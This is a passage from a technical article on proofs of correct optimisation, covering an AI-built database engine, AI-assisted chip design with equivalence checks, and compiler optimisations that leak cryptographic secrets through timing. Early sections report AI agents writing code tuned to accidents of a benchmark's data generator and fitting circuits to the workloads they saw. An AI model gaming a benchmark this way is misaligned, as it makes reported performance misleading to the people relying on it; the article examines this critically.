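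GenDB-V also has a mode with plain storage, in which the reported gains were much smaller. There Neumann found that the agents had built in knowledge of the program that generates the benchmark's data. This program numbers customers 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the code looked for customer k in row k − 1, counting rows from 0. Order numbers run from 1 to 7, then from 32 to 39, then from 64 to 71, and so on. The code therefore looked for order k in row

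8 × (k / 32) + (k mod 32) − 1,

where the division drops the remainder. For order 33, this gives 8 + 1 − 1 = 8, the ninth row, which is right.

The code checks that it has found the right row and falls back to a slow search if it hasn't. The answer is therefore always correct and the proof is valid, but the theorem doesn't cover speed. Neumann pointed out that deleting a single row could move the others and force the engine to use the slow search.

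Jiale Lao agreed with these observations in the comments, but argued that GenDB-V builds an engine for one customer's data and regular queries, so it is meant to use knowledge of both, and that the paper's main contribution is verification. Lao accepted that an optimisation can fairly rely on a property that the customer declares or the storage creates, but not on an accident of the data generator. Neumann replied that the title had still presented the system as a replacement for existing engines.

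Lao and Trummer have since changed their paper's title and added a step in which an agent builds databases that make its own code slow, then rewrites the code and its proofs. They tested the resulting code with plain storage on the original database and on 29 others that the agents had never seen. In the table, a "very slow" run either reached its time limit or took both over a second and more than ten times as long as the fastest system.

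| System | Original database: total time | Very slow runs (of 198) | Unseen databases: total time | Very slow runs (of 5,060) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDB | 1,310 s | 47 | 4,018 s | 26 |
| Umbra | 567 s | 9 | 3,443 s | 22 |
| GenDB-V before the new step | 165 s | 0 | 13,827 s | 1,215 |
| GenDB-V after the new step | 182 s | 0 | 141 s | 0 |

The third row confirms Neumann's prediction. Nearly a quarter of the runs on unseen databases were very slow, although every program had a valid proof. The new step removed all of these slow runs and made the code only about 8% slower on the original database.

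The totals for unseen databases exaggerate GenDB-V's remaining advantage. Five runs of one query account for about 3,000 seconds of DuckDB's total and about the same amount of Umbra's. Without those runs, GenDB-V would be about seven times as fast as DuckDB and three times as fast as Umbra. It was slower than Umbra in some conditions, taking about 1.4 times as long when the rows were no longer sorted by key.

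The tests on unseen databases also use new data but the same 22 kinds of query, so they don't show how the method would handle new kinds. For those, Lao and Trummer have a general engine, also proved correct, which was 1.09 to 5.02 times as fast as DuckDB and Umbra in total time on two benchmarks. They have not yet applied the new step to that engine. The speedups of 22 to 61 times apply only to storage and code built for one database.

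## AI in chip design: what equivalence checks cover

Chip designers have long required proof that their optimised designs are correct, because a company cannot patch a chip's wiring after manufacture and one logic error may mean making the chip again. The usual proof is an equivalence check, in which a tool tries to show that the old and new versions of a circuit give the same outputs for the same inputs. Engineers normally check one block at a time, so the result depends on what they assume about the neighbouring blocks.

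### Comparing the logic between registers

A logic gate's output depends only on its present inputs. Registers store bits and load new values at each tick of the chip's clock. During each clock cycle, signals travel from one set of registers through gates to the next set.

A combinational equivalence check compares only the gates. The tool pairs each register in the old circuit with one in the new circuit. It treats the stored bits and the block's inputs together as one input, x, and treats the block's outputs and the next values of the registers as the result. It then asks a solver for an x such that

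old(x) ≠ new(x).

If no combination of inputs and register values makes the two circuits differ, then circuits that start in the same state will still agree after one clock tick, and therefore after any number of ticks. The tool only has to check a single tick, so the method works on very large designs.

An engineer can also give the tool an assumption A about the inputs. The solver then looks for an x such that

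A(x) ∧ old(x) ≠ new(x),

and ignores every difference that appears only when A is false.

### A block that receives only digits

Suppose a block receives a digit from 0 to 9 as four bits, b₃b₂b₁b₀, and must report whether it is nine. Nine is 1001 in binary, so the full test is

b₃ ∧ ¬b₂ ∧ ¬b₁ ∧ b₀.

Of the decimal digits, only 8 (1000) and 9 (1001) have a top bit of 1, and the bottom bit distinguishes them. The block can therefore use the shorter test b₃ ∧ b₀ for 9. Designers call the values 10 to 15 "don't-cares" because the block's output for them does not matter as long as they never arrive.

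| Value received | Bits | Full test | Short test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1000 | no | no |
| 9 | 1001 | nine | nine |
| 10 | 1010 | no | no |
| 11 | 1011 | no | nine |
| 12 | 1100 | no | no |
| 13 | 1101 | no | nine |
| 14 | 1110 | no | no |
| 15 | 1111 | no | nine |

Without an assumption about x, the checker rejects the short test and gives 11, 13 or 15 as a counterexample. If the engineer adds the assumption that x is at most 9, the checker accepts the test. The proof is then valid, but someone still has to show that the neighbouring block sends only digits. If the assumption appears only in the settings of that check, a designer might later use the spare code 11 for a minus sign. The neighbouring block can still pass all its own checks, but this block will report every minus sign as nine.

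A don't-care can also come from the other side of a boundary, when nothing uses a block's output. *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026) describes using this to save power. If the downstream logic isn't using a register's output, the chip can stop that register's clock. For example, a circuit may compute both a sum and a product and then select one. While it selects the sum, the register holding the product can keep an old value. This is safe until someone adds a connection that reads the product register directly.

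Two such changes can each be correct and still fail together, as LLVM's passes did. Suppose the neighbour sends 0 when it has no digit to send. One optimiser makes it send 11 instead, which takes fewer gates. This is correct if the block uses the full test, which gives "no" for both 0 and 11. Another optimiser shortens the test, which is correct if the neighbour sends only digits. With both changes, the block reports nine whenever the neighbour is idle. To catch this, engineers have to check each change against the current version of the other block, or check the two new blocks together.

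### When registers move

A combinational check needs the registers in the two circuits to match, but an optimiser may move or remove them. Suppose a circuit stores two input bits in registers a and b and outputs a ∧ b. A smaller version computes the AND of the input bits before the clock tick and stores the result in a single register. The outputs are the same, but neither a nor b has a counterpart in the new circuit.

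A sequential equivalence check handles this by comparing outputs over time. It starts both circuits from their reset states and tries to prove that they agree at every tick, for every permitted sequence of inputs. As in CompCert's proofs, this requires a relation R between the states of the two versions. Here R is r = a ∧ b, and the tool must show that:

- R is true after reset;
- whenever R is true, the outputs agree;
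- if R is true and both circuits receive the same permitted input, R is still true after the next tick.

The reset values matter. If a and b reset to 1 but r resets to 0, the first outputs differ.

A sequential check that starts from reset can also rule out states that never occur. Suppose the digit in the earlier example comes from a counter inside the block that repeatedly counts from 0 to 9. A combinational check allows the counter's four registers to hold any value, so it rejects the short test for "nine". A sequential check can prove that the counter never passes 9 and accept the short test, without assuming anything about a neighbouring block.

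Two versions with 100 register bits each have up to 2²⁰⁰ combined states, so the tool may fail to find a suitable R. Such a failure does not mean the circuit is wrong, as the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) notes in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* (2026).

### Unneeded bits in a Google chip

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to code and an evolutionary search keeps the better ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an already highly optimised arithmetic circuit used for matrix multiplication. Google included the change in a forthcoming version of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

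Bits can be unnecessary because of the circuit itself or because of its neighbours. Suppose a circuit multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products, keeping the total in 24 bits. The largest possible total is

16 × 255² = 1,040,400,

which is less than 2²⁰. The top four bits are therefore always 0, and an optimiser can remove them whatever the neighbours do. If the neighbours never send a number above 100, the total is at most 160,000, which fits in 18 bits. Removing those two further bits is safe only while the neighbours keep to that limit.

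Google DeepMind does not explain why the bits in its circuit were unnecessary, and it describes the check only as "robust verification methods" that had to confirm the circuit still worked. Google DeepMind (2026) later reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, described one of AlphaEvolve's circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of TPUs. A formal check is especially useful for such a circuit because a human reviewer may not see why it works.

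### Jalapeño, AMD and two RISC-V cores

OpenAI published more figures on 18 November 2026, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The company had used its models since early 2025 to improve circuits in its Jalapeño chip. The models tried different logic for the same function, moved work between clock cycles, shared hardware between operations and reduced the data that registers had to store.

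Leiphone illustrates this kind of change with the sum of 16 products. A simple circuit adds them one after another, so the last addition can't start until the other 14 are done. A tree adds neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of those results, and finishes in four rounds. Both circuits perform 15 additions, and with whole numbers and enough bits they always give the same total. With floating-point numbers, the order of the additions affects the rounding, so an exact equivalence check could reject the tree.

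According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its models' changes reduced the area of standard cells, the ready-made groups of gates that designers use to build a chip, by about 13% in Jalapeño's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. One adder and one multiplier each became about 15% smaller. The adder still took two clock cycles, while the multiplier went from two cycles to one.

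OpenAI also worked with the chip maker AMD on important blocks of AMD's leading graphics processor. Engineers had already spent years optimising these blocks, but the models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says this amounts to about a year's normal progress, made in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and plans to use others later. On blocks of AMD's next leading CPU, the gains were below 10%. Leiphone cautions that OpenAI has not said how the 14% splits between power, speed and area, and that the figure does not apply to the whole processor.

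For the AMD work, the models rewrote the RTL code, and tools from the chip-software company Synopsys checked whether each edit preserved the block's behaviour. Leiphone reports that OpenAI did not say which equivalence checks it used, how it related the old registers to the new ones, or how many versions it tried. ifeng reports that engineers confirmed Jalapeño's improvements when they tested the manufactured chip. OpenAI had earlier said in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI shortened the chip's verification work, but did not describe the checks.

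OpenAI tested its models separately on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processors that use the RISC-V instruction set. One task was to make the existing design faster, and the other was to design a processor from only a written specification and an interface. In each of the 9,881 scored runs, a design got zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. Otherwise, its score depended on its estimated clock speed and how many instructions it completed per clock cycle on hidden programs.

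All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from the specification. This may be partly because the specification required less. According to ifeng, OpenAI warned that a new design could leave out performance counters and some extra instructions that the original had. An equivalence check against the original would find these omissions, but it would also reject many legitimate new designs, because a processor with a different internal structure finishes its instructions at different times. The functional checks allow these timing differences, but they also accept designs that lack the counters and extra instructions.

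### A multiplier that finishes early

The same timing problem affects Jalapeño's one-cycle multiplier. Suppose a block sends 3 × 4 to a multiplier in cycle 1 and 5 × 6 in cycle 2.

| Cycle | Two-cycle multiplier outputs | One-cycle multiplier outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | – |

If the receiving block still collects the first answer in cycle 3, it now gets 30 instead of 12. Both multipliers do the arithmetic correctly, but an ordinary sequential check would reject the new one because the outputs differ in cycle 2.

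An engineer can tell the tool to compare each output of the new multiplier with the old multiplier's output one cycle later. That check can prove the products are right, but it does not cover the blocks that use them. The engineer also has to change those blocks to collect the products earlier, and then check a larger block that contains both the multiplier and the blocks that use it. If the larger block is also faster than before, the same problem arises for whatever uses its outputs.

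Some interfaces don't require a fixed delay. In a "valid-ready" interface, the sender signals when its data is valid and the receiver signals when it is ready, so an answer may arrive early. But the registers between them may also hold data until the receiver is ready, and Leiphone describes how removing one of these registers can then cause an error. Suppose the old circuit could hold two results while the receiver paused, and the new one can hold only one. The new circuit will pass tests in which the receiver never pauses. If the receiver pauses and another result arrives, the circuit may overwrite a result, lose it or send it twice, unless the designer has added other storage or a way to stop the sender.

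Neither Leiphone nor ifeng describes any check of the logic around OpenAI's multiplier. The best evidence that the multiplier works inside the chip is that the finished chip works. Shan and colleagues' comparison of models' answers on Jalapeño and on Nvidia's chips makes a frequent error of the kind in the table very unlikely, since it would corrupt a large share of the calculations. The comparison is weaker evidence against an error that occurs only with a rare combination of pauses and requests.

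### Stopping the clock to save power

Published research systems give more detail about their checks. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOGATE*, had language-model agents rewrite RTL code to reduce a chip's dynamic power, which is the power it uses when signals switch. The usual formula for it is

P = α × C × V² × f,

where α is how often the signals switch, C is the electrical capacitance they have to charge, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. By the time engineers write RTL code, they have usually fixed the other three, so they try to lower α.

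Clock gating saves power by stopping the clock to registers whose values are not about to change. Each gate takes up space, so several registers should share one, but a shared gate can stop the clock only when none of its registers needs to change. For example, if register A stays the same in cycles 1, 2 and 4 of a four-cycle period, and register B in cycles 1, 3 and 4, each is idle 75% of the time, but a shared gate can stop the clock only in cycles 1 and 4, or 50% of the time. AUTOGATE records which registers change during a simulated workload and groups those that tend to be idle together. AI agents then rewrite the code so that the design tools insert suitable gates.

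AUTOGATE uses a workload to find candidate rewrites and a commercial equivalence checker to decide whether to accept them, because a pattern in one workload does not prove that a rewrite is safe. The simplest rewrite changes `q <= d`, which stores a new value at every tick, to `if (en) q <= d`, which stores one only when the signal `en` is on. The two are equivalent only if `d` already equals `q` whenever `en` is off. That might be true throughout a simulation of millions of cycles only because the workload never included an exception. Another rewrite, `if (q != d) q <= d`, needs no assumption, because storing a value that is already there changes nothing.

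Every candidate also has to pass simulation and a timing check. The agents optimise the smallest modules first and work on independent modules in parallel. AUTOGATE then merges the accepted changes and checks the parent module again. If each changed module is equivalent to its original on every possible input, the changes should combine safely. If a check relied on an assumption about a neighbouring module, the parent check might expose a conflict like the one between the "nine" test and its idle neighbour.

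Wang and colleagues reduced dynamic power by an average of 49.31% on six small designs and by 19.34% on NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator with about 103,000 lines of code. The baseline already used the design tool's most aggressive automatic clock gating. The figure for the small designs is a less certain guide to practice. A language model wrote the workloads for those designs, which came without any, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent can fit a small design closely to the workload it sees.

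They measured this effect on two production designs, each with 13 workloads.

| Design | Optimised for | Workloads that used less power | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one workload | 9 of 13 | 5.92% |
| A | two workloads | 12 of 13 | 6.86% |
| B | one workload | 6 of 13 | 0.29% |
| B | two workloads | 12 of 13 | 0.45% |

When the agents optimised design A for a single workload, another workload used almost 11% more power than before. As with GenDB-V, the proof covers the outputs but not the efficiency gains.

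### Checking every edit against the original

*ARES* (Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues, 2026) optimises area, power and delay together. It scores each version of a design by dividing each of the three by its value in the original design and multiplying the results. A version with 80% of the area, 90% of the power and the same delay scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72. A language model edits the best version so far, and ARES keeps an edit only if it lowers the score.

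Before ARES measures a candidate, it must pass a long random test and a sequential equivalence check. Both compare the candidate with the original design, however many edits separate the two. ARES also verifies the gates that the design tools generate from the code, which should catch mistakes in that translation.

ARES receives only the design and a testbench, a program that supplies test inputs. It gets no description of the neighbouring blocks, which might show, for instance, that only digits arrive. The resulting design is easier to reuse, but it can't include optimisations that depend on those blocks. A strict check that requires identical outputs at every clock cycle would also reject a change like OpenAI's one-cycle multiplier.

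The remaining freedom still allowed large gains. On three designs that Cuyckens and colleagues had not used to tune the system, ARES lowered the score by 22–28% with Claude Opus 4.6 and by 18–34% with GPT-5.5. When it started from a multiply-and-add circuit that a language model had drafted, ARES closed an average of 91% of the gap to a version experts had optimised by hand.

The choice of design tool affects such figures. An earlier benchmark, RTL-OPT, showed that a weak tool can make an agent look better than it is, because a commercial tool would have made the same improvement by itself. Cuyckens and colleagues cite this finding and therefore measured their results with commercial tools.

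### The circuit that used more than its wires

All these checks treat a signal as 0 or 1. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented a circuit that depended on physical effects that this description omits. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the circuit, which used a 10 × 10 corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells and connections a user can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or external components to help it measure time. This was hard because the cells respond within nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond.

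Thompson used a genetic algorithm to design the circuit. It started with 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one into the real chip, played both tones and scored how much the output differed between them. Higher-scoring configurations had more descendants, which combined parts of their parents' strings with a few random changes. After several thousand generations, the output stayed at one voltage for the low tone and at another for the high tone.

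Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values. Most of the 100 cells made no difference, but some affected the circuit's performance even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Thompson suggested that they might influence their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

An ordinary design tool would delete those cells, since no logical path connects them to the output. An equivalence checker would confirm that the deletion does not change the circuit's logic, but the real circuit would work less well or stop working. The proof would be valid for a model that contains only gates and wires.

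The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. Thompson found that it worked properly within the range of about 10 °C it was exposed to during evolution, and less well outside that range. When he loaded the same configuration into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by 7% and took about another 100 generations to recover. Regions with identical logic differ slightly in their physical properties, and the circuit had adapted to those of its original region.

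Conventional design keeps such effects from influencing the logic. Signals may pass through intermediate voltages or briefly take wrong values, as long as they settle before the next clock tick. Engineers check this with a separate timing analysis over a range of temperatures, voltages and manufacturing differences. They also check for interference between wires and dips in the supply voltage. An equivalence check assumes that the design has passed all these checks.

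AI systems that edit RTL code work within these rules, so they cannot deliberately use stray coupling of the kind Thompson's circuit relied on. Their edits can still have physical side effects: sharing one adder between distant parts of a chip can lengthen the wires, and restarting the clock to many registers at once can make the supply voltage dip. Such a change can pass an equivalence check but still fail a physical check, which is why AUTOGATE checks timing separately.

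Measuring candidates on real hardware can be safe. CryptOpt did so with a checker that ensured undocumented details of the processor could affect only speed. Thompson's search had no such check, and the circuit it produced depended on the physical details of its chip to work at all.

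## Secrecy and timing: what a correct optimisation can still destroy

An optimisation that changes only a program's speed is harmless in most software, but in cryptography it can reveal a secret. If the running time depends on a secret key, someone who measures that time may be able to work out the key. An optimisation can create such a dependence, or leave a password in memory, without changing any result, so a proof of refinement will still succeed.

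### Why refinement does not protect secrets

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system that holds a secret bit h and outputs 0, 1 or h, choosing freely each time. Its security policy is that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The system satisfies this policy, but one of its refinements always outputs h.

| Secret bit | Original may output | Refinement outputs |
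|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The new system does only what the old one allowed, but it reveals the secret every time. Compilers make similar choices. LLVM's freeze instruction may turn poison into any ordinary value, and the fastest option is to use whatever the register already holds, which might be part of a key.

A system allows a set T of runs. An ordinary property, such as "the result is never negative", is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system has the property if T ⊆ P. A refinement allows a set T′ ⊆ T, so T′ ⊆ P. Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set H of acceptable systems, each of which is itself a set of runs. The system has the hyperproperty if T ∈ H, but this does not imply that T′ ∈ H. Refinement is guaranteed to preserve only hyperproperties that are "subset-closed", meaning that removing runs from an acceptable system always leaves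 an acceptable system.

Some secrecy policies are subset-closed, meaning that a system that satisfies them still does after some of its possible runs are removed. One such policy requires any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start to look the same throughout. Removing runs cannot create a pair that violates it. The system above never satisfied this stricter policy, because its outputs vary. Two runs are enough to show a violation, so a verifier can treat two copies of the program as a single system, give them the same public inputs but different secrets, and prove that their visible outputs always match.

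Even this policy protects only what the proof defines as visible. CompCert's theorem, for example, covers calls to external functions but not running time or the old contents of memory. Simply adding running time to the visible behaviour would not help, because a faster program would then do something the original never did, and refinement would rule out the optimisation.

### A password that stays in memory

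D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, describe a function that reads a password, computes a hash (a short code derived from the password), and then overwrites the password with zeros. Nothing reads the password variable after that, so the compiler can delete the overwriting to save time. This optimisation is called dead store elimination, and researchers have proved it correct in several ways. Under C's rules, a local variable ceases to exist when its function returns, but the password stays in the machine's memory until something else overwrites it, and a bug elsewhere in the program may expose it.

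D'Silva and colleagues call this the correctness-security gap. They trace it to proofs that model the state of the program but not the state of the machine that runs it. Other correct optimisations have similar effects:

- Inlining can merge the password function's memory with its caller's, so the password may stay there for as long as the caller runs.
- Suppose a program stores a secret value only if it has the right privileges, and 0 otherwise. If the compiler expects the privileged case to be common, it may store the secret first and replace it with 0 when the privileges are missing. The secret is then briefly in memory during an unprivileged run.
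- A programmer may give both sides of an "if" the same amount of arithmetic, so that they take equally long. If one side repeats a calculation, the compiler may do it only once, and that side becomes faster.

Developers disagree about who is at fault. Xu, Lu and colleagues explain in *Silent Bugs Matter* that compiler developers expect users to know the language specification and its assumptions, while users may wrongly assume that their code is secure.

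Programmers can wipe memory with special functions, such as Microsoft's `SecureZeroMemory`, or use C's `volatile` keyword, which requires the compiler to perform every read and write of a variable. D'Silva and colleagues point out that developers often misuse `volatile` and that compilers have mistranslated it. Switching off all optimisation is impractical because it can make a program about five times slower.

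Checking each result afterwards, as translation validation does, is also much harder for secrecy than for correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that a checker can decide in polynomial time whether removing dead stores was correct. Deciding whether it introduced a new leak is PSPACE-hard even for programs with finitely many states, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. For programs in general, no algorithm can always decide it. Deng and Namjoshi therefore wrote an efficient algorithm that removes dead stores without adding leaks, though it may keep some stores it could safely remove. They also showed that for several other optimisations, correctness is enough to guarantee security.

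### Constant-time code

A side channel leaks information through something other than a program's intended outputs, such as its running time or power use. Cryptographers guard against timing leaks by writing "constant-time" code, whose timing must not depend on secrets, though it may take longer on a longer message. This code never branches on a secret. It also never uses a secret to choose a memory address, because a processor can read recently used memory faster. It may also have to avoid instructions such as division, which take longer for some numbers on some processors.

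For example, to choose between x and y according to a secret bit, a programmer can write

`mask = -bit; r = (y & mask) | (x & ~mask);`

If the bit is 1, the mask is all ones and r becomes y. If the bit is 0, the mask is all zeros and r becomes x. The source code performs the same operations either way.

LLVM can undo this. Its InstCombine pass replaces the pattern with a single `select` instruction, meaning "y if the bit is 1, otherwise x". The backend then translates the `select` into machine code. On 64-bit x86 processors it often uses a conditional move, which takes the same time in both cases. On a processor without such an instruction, it may insert a branch. It may also use the bit to choose which address to read, which leaks the bit through memory timing. All these versions compute the same r, so each refines the original.

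Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, traced how several passes in LLVM 18 cause such leaks. In one example, the RSA encryption code in BearSSL, a cryptographic library, reads every entry of a table and uses a mask to keep only the secret one. InstCombine turns the mask into a `select`, which any of three later optimisations can turn into a branch.

| Optimisations switched off | What happens to the `select` |
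|---|---|
| None | Loop unswitching turns it into a branch that skips a loop |
| Loop unswitching | Vectorisation leaves the backend with vector selections, which it turns into branches |
| Loop unswitching and vectorisation | The backend first uses a conditional move, then replaces it with a branch |
| These two and the replacement of conditional moves | It remains a conditional move, so the code is constant-time |

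One pass can also undo the damage done by another. In similar code for digital signatures, when loop unswitching is disabled, LLVM unrolls the loop and then turns the `select` back into mask arithmetic. When Geimer and Maurice also disabled unrolling, the leak returned. A developer therefore can't tell whether a pass is safe without knowing which passes run before and after it.

### How often compilers introduce leaks

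In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries with GCC versions 5 to 13 and LLVM versions 5 to 18, for six kinds of processor and at up to seven optimisation levels. They ran the cryptographic functions in an emulator with different keys and compared which instructions ran and which addresses the program used. They tried to filter out leaks already in the source code.

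Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled, 429 (7.5%) had at least one secret-dependent branch and 368 (6.4%) had at least one secret-dependent memory access. Five of the eight libraries were affected, including HACL*. Its source code comes with a formal proof that it has no such leaks, but the proof did not cover the changes LLVM made to the code afterwards.

These percentages describe the combinations the researchers built, not the software people have installed. Leaks were more common on MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors than on 64-bit x86 and ARM. The study's total of 13,341 issues is an even worse measure of risk, because it counts the same fault many times, and Schneider and colleagues did not assess how many of the leaks an attacker could exploit. But their method can also miss leaks that appear only with untested keys.

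Some of the optimisations did not even save time. In the Botan library, LLVM 15 for RISC-V added a branch to skip an exclusive-or (XOR) whenever one of its inputs was 0, but the branch takes longer than the XOR.

In *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz tested more compilers, including CompCert, but only on x86. They found leaks in 93 of 127 algorithms and in 1,845 of 12,917 test cases. Many of these leaks were already in the source code, as in ciphers that use secret values as table indices. Their tests on small building blocks are better evidence of the compilers' own effect. A third of the samples that looked constant-time in C leaked once compiled, while 56% of those that leaked in C became constant-time.

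Newer compilers are sometimes only slightly worse than older ones. Schneider and colleagues found more affected binaries from LLVM 12 onwards, when LLVM began to simplify masks more aggressively. But Geimer and Maurice counted individual leaks and found that LLVM 18 added only a few compared with LLVM 12. In their tests, GCC added leaks only to small examples that used C's `a ? b : c` operator, which GCC represents as a branch.

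Less optimisation can also cause leaks. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) mentions exploitable leaks in two encryption schemes, Kyber and HQC, whose code divides secret values by a constant. Compilers usually replace such a division with a multiplication and a shift. At some lower optimisation settings, they instead use the processor's division instruction, whose timing can depend on the secret.

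An analysis tool can miss a leak if the program is transformed before the tool checks it. In *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) found that decompilers, which turn machine code back into a higher-level language, can optimise a leak away before the analysis begins. They also constructed exploitable programs that two popular analysis tools accepted as constant-time because of the tools' own internal transformations.

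### One branch in Kyber

Another leak in Kyber shows how little an attacker may need. Kyber, now standardised as ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key and should resist attacks by quantum computers. One of its functions turns each bit of a secret message into either 0 or 1665. The reference code, written by Kyber's designers, did this with a mask:

`mask = -bit; r = mask & 1665;`

In June 2024, *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (Purnal, 2024) reported that Clang versions 15 to 18 could turn this code into a branch on the secret bit. This happened on x86 processors at settings such as `-Os`, which makes programs smaller. According to PQShield, the security company where Purnal found the leak, Clang produced the same machine code from this careful version as from a simple one with an "if".

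The function runs only once during a decryption that takes more than 100,000 clock cycles, but Purnal demonstrated that timing complete decryptions on a laptop was enough to recover a secret key in under ten minutes. NVD's *CVE-2024-36405* (2024) records that liboqs, a library that uses the reference code, fixed the problem in version 0.10.1.

Kyber's developers repaired the reference code by moving the selection into a separate file, so that the compiler can't tell, while compiling that file, that the condition is always a single bit. In the discussion of Purnal's report, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked whether link-time optimisation, which optimises the files together, would undo the repair. The repair is safe only if the compiler never optimises across the file boundary, which neither the C standard nor the compiler guarantees.

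Bernstein recommended combining the bit with a `volatile` variable that always contains 0. The arithmetic stays the same, but the compiler must read the variable and may not assume that it is 0, so it can't deduce that the result is a single bit. This technique slows down some loops. Bernstein thought writing the code in assembly was more convincing, because the compiler does not optimise it, and argued that computer-checked proofs are easier for assembly than for C.

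Code with a correctness proof can have the same problem. Another participant, Michael Scott, showed a selection function generated by Fiat Cryptography, the tool that provides CryptOpt's starting point. Clang compiled it to a conditional move on 64-bit x86 but to a branch on 64-bit RISC-V.

### Repairs in the compiler

The quickest fix is to turn off the optimisations that cause the leaks. Geimer and Maurice disabled loop unswitching in both LLVM 18 and GCC 13. In LLVM they also disabled loop vectorisation and the replacement of conditional moves, and in GCC they disabled two optimisations that rearrange branches. In their tests, this removed every leak that the compilers had added to constant-time code.

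| Compiler and settings | Average slowdown, BearSSL | Average slowdown, MbedTLS |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM 18, all three disabled | 3.30% | 0.71% |
| LLVM 18, vectorisation left on | 0.80% | 0.77% |
| GCC 13 | 0.43% | 1.14% |

Geimer and Maurice do not consider these slowdowns significant because individual operations varied so much. The flags therefore have little effect on speed, but they only disable optimisations known to cause leaks, and a later compiler may add others.

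Programmers could also tell the compiler which selections must stay constant-time. The security company Trail of Bits is developing a function for this, `__builtin_ct_select(condition, a, b)`, which it describes in *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025). LLVM would carry the selection through its passes as a special instruction, then use a conditional move where the processor has one and mask arithmetic elsewhere. In early tests, the code stayed constant-time at every optimisation level tried, with what Trail of Bits calls minimal overhead for most operations.

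The function protects only the selection. The original proposal, Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support*, excludes leaks through memory and speculative execution and does not cover operations such as division. Several LLVM developers wanted a special type for secret values, so that the compiler could control everything a program does with them. Other contributors replied that this would take far more work and that LLVM would need a constant-time selection anyway. Friedman (2025), reviewing *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, remained "generally skeptical of this approach". Alexandre (2026) was still revising the part for 64-bit ARM processors, *Native ct.select support for ARM64*, in May 2026.

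A verified compiler can offer a stronger guarantee. Let leak(p, k) be the list of branches that program p takes and addresses it uses when the secret is k, with the public inputs fixed. The source program s is constant-time if this list is the same for every secret. The compiler preserves the property if, for the compiled program t and any two secrets k and k′,

leak(s, k) = leak(s, k′) implies leak(t, k) = leak(t, k′).

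This condition allows optimisation because t may take different branches from s and finish sooner, as long as t leaks the same information for both secrets. If the compiler replaces Kyber's mask with a branch, leak(s, k) stays the same for every secret but leak(t, k) does not, so the condition fails. The proof is harder than CompCert's original one because it must compare two runs of the source program with two runs of the compiled program.

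*Preservation of Speculative Constant time by Compilation* (2025) notes that researchers have proved this kind of preservation for a slightly modified CompCert and for the compiler of Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code. Schneider and colleagues say that such compilers are rarely used because they support fewer processors and produce slower code than GCC and LLVM. Jasmin also requires developers to rewrite their libraries in a new language.

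*Smooth, Integrated Proofs* carries constant-time proofs from source code down to RISC-V machine code. In its model, division leaks its operands, so a programmer who divides a secret cannot complete the proof. The programmer has to write the multiplication and shift explicitly instead of relying on the compiler to substitute them for the division.

*FreeSBee* (2026) goes further by changing code that is not already constant-time. An analysis in CompCert finds the parts of a program that depend on secrets, and a new pass removes the timing differences. The developers tested it on the AES cipher by measuring timing and analysing the machine code.

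### When other code is hostile

A secret may also leak to code that someone links into the program. Suppose a module keeps a key in a private variable, which the source language stops other modules from reading. After compilation, a malicious machine-code library may still be able to read it. CompCert's extensions for mixed programs require the other code to behave in certain ways, and an attacker has no reason to write code that meets those requirements.

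In 2019 Carmine Abate and others set out criteria for compilers that must cope with hostile code. Let P be a module, P↓ its compiled form and C any machine code linked with it. To preserve every hyperproperty, there must be some source-level code D, which may depend on P and C, such that

Beh(C[P↓]) = Beh(D[P]).

The hostile machine code can then do only what some source-level code could also do, so a programmer can reason about attacks entirely in the source language. The two sets must be equal, because a subset would allow the same kind of leak as the system that always outputs h. Ordinary properties need only the weaker condition that each behaviour of C[P↓] is possible with some D, which may differ between behaviours.

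These criteria cover timing only if Beh includes it. They are also hard to meet, because the compiled program may need extra checks to enforce rules that the source language enforces automatically.

### Shortcuts inside the processor

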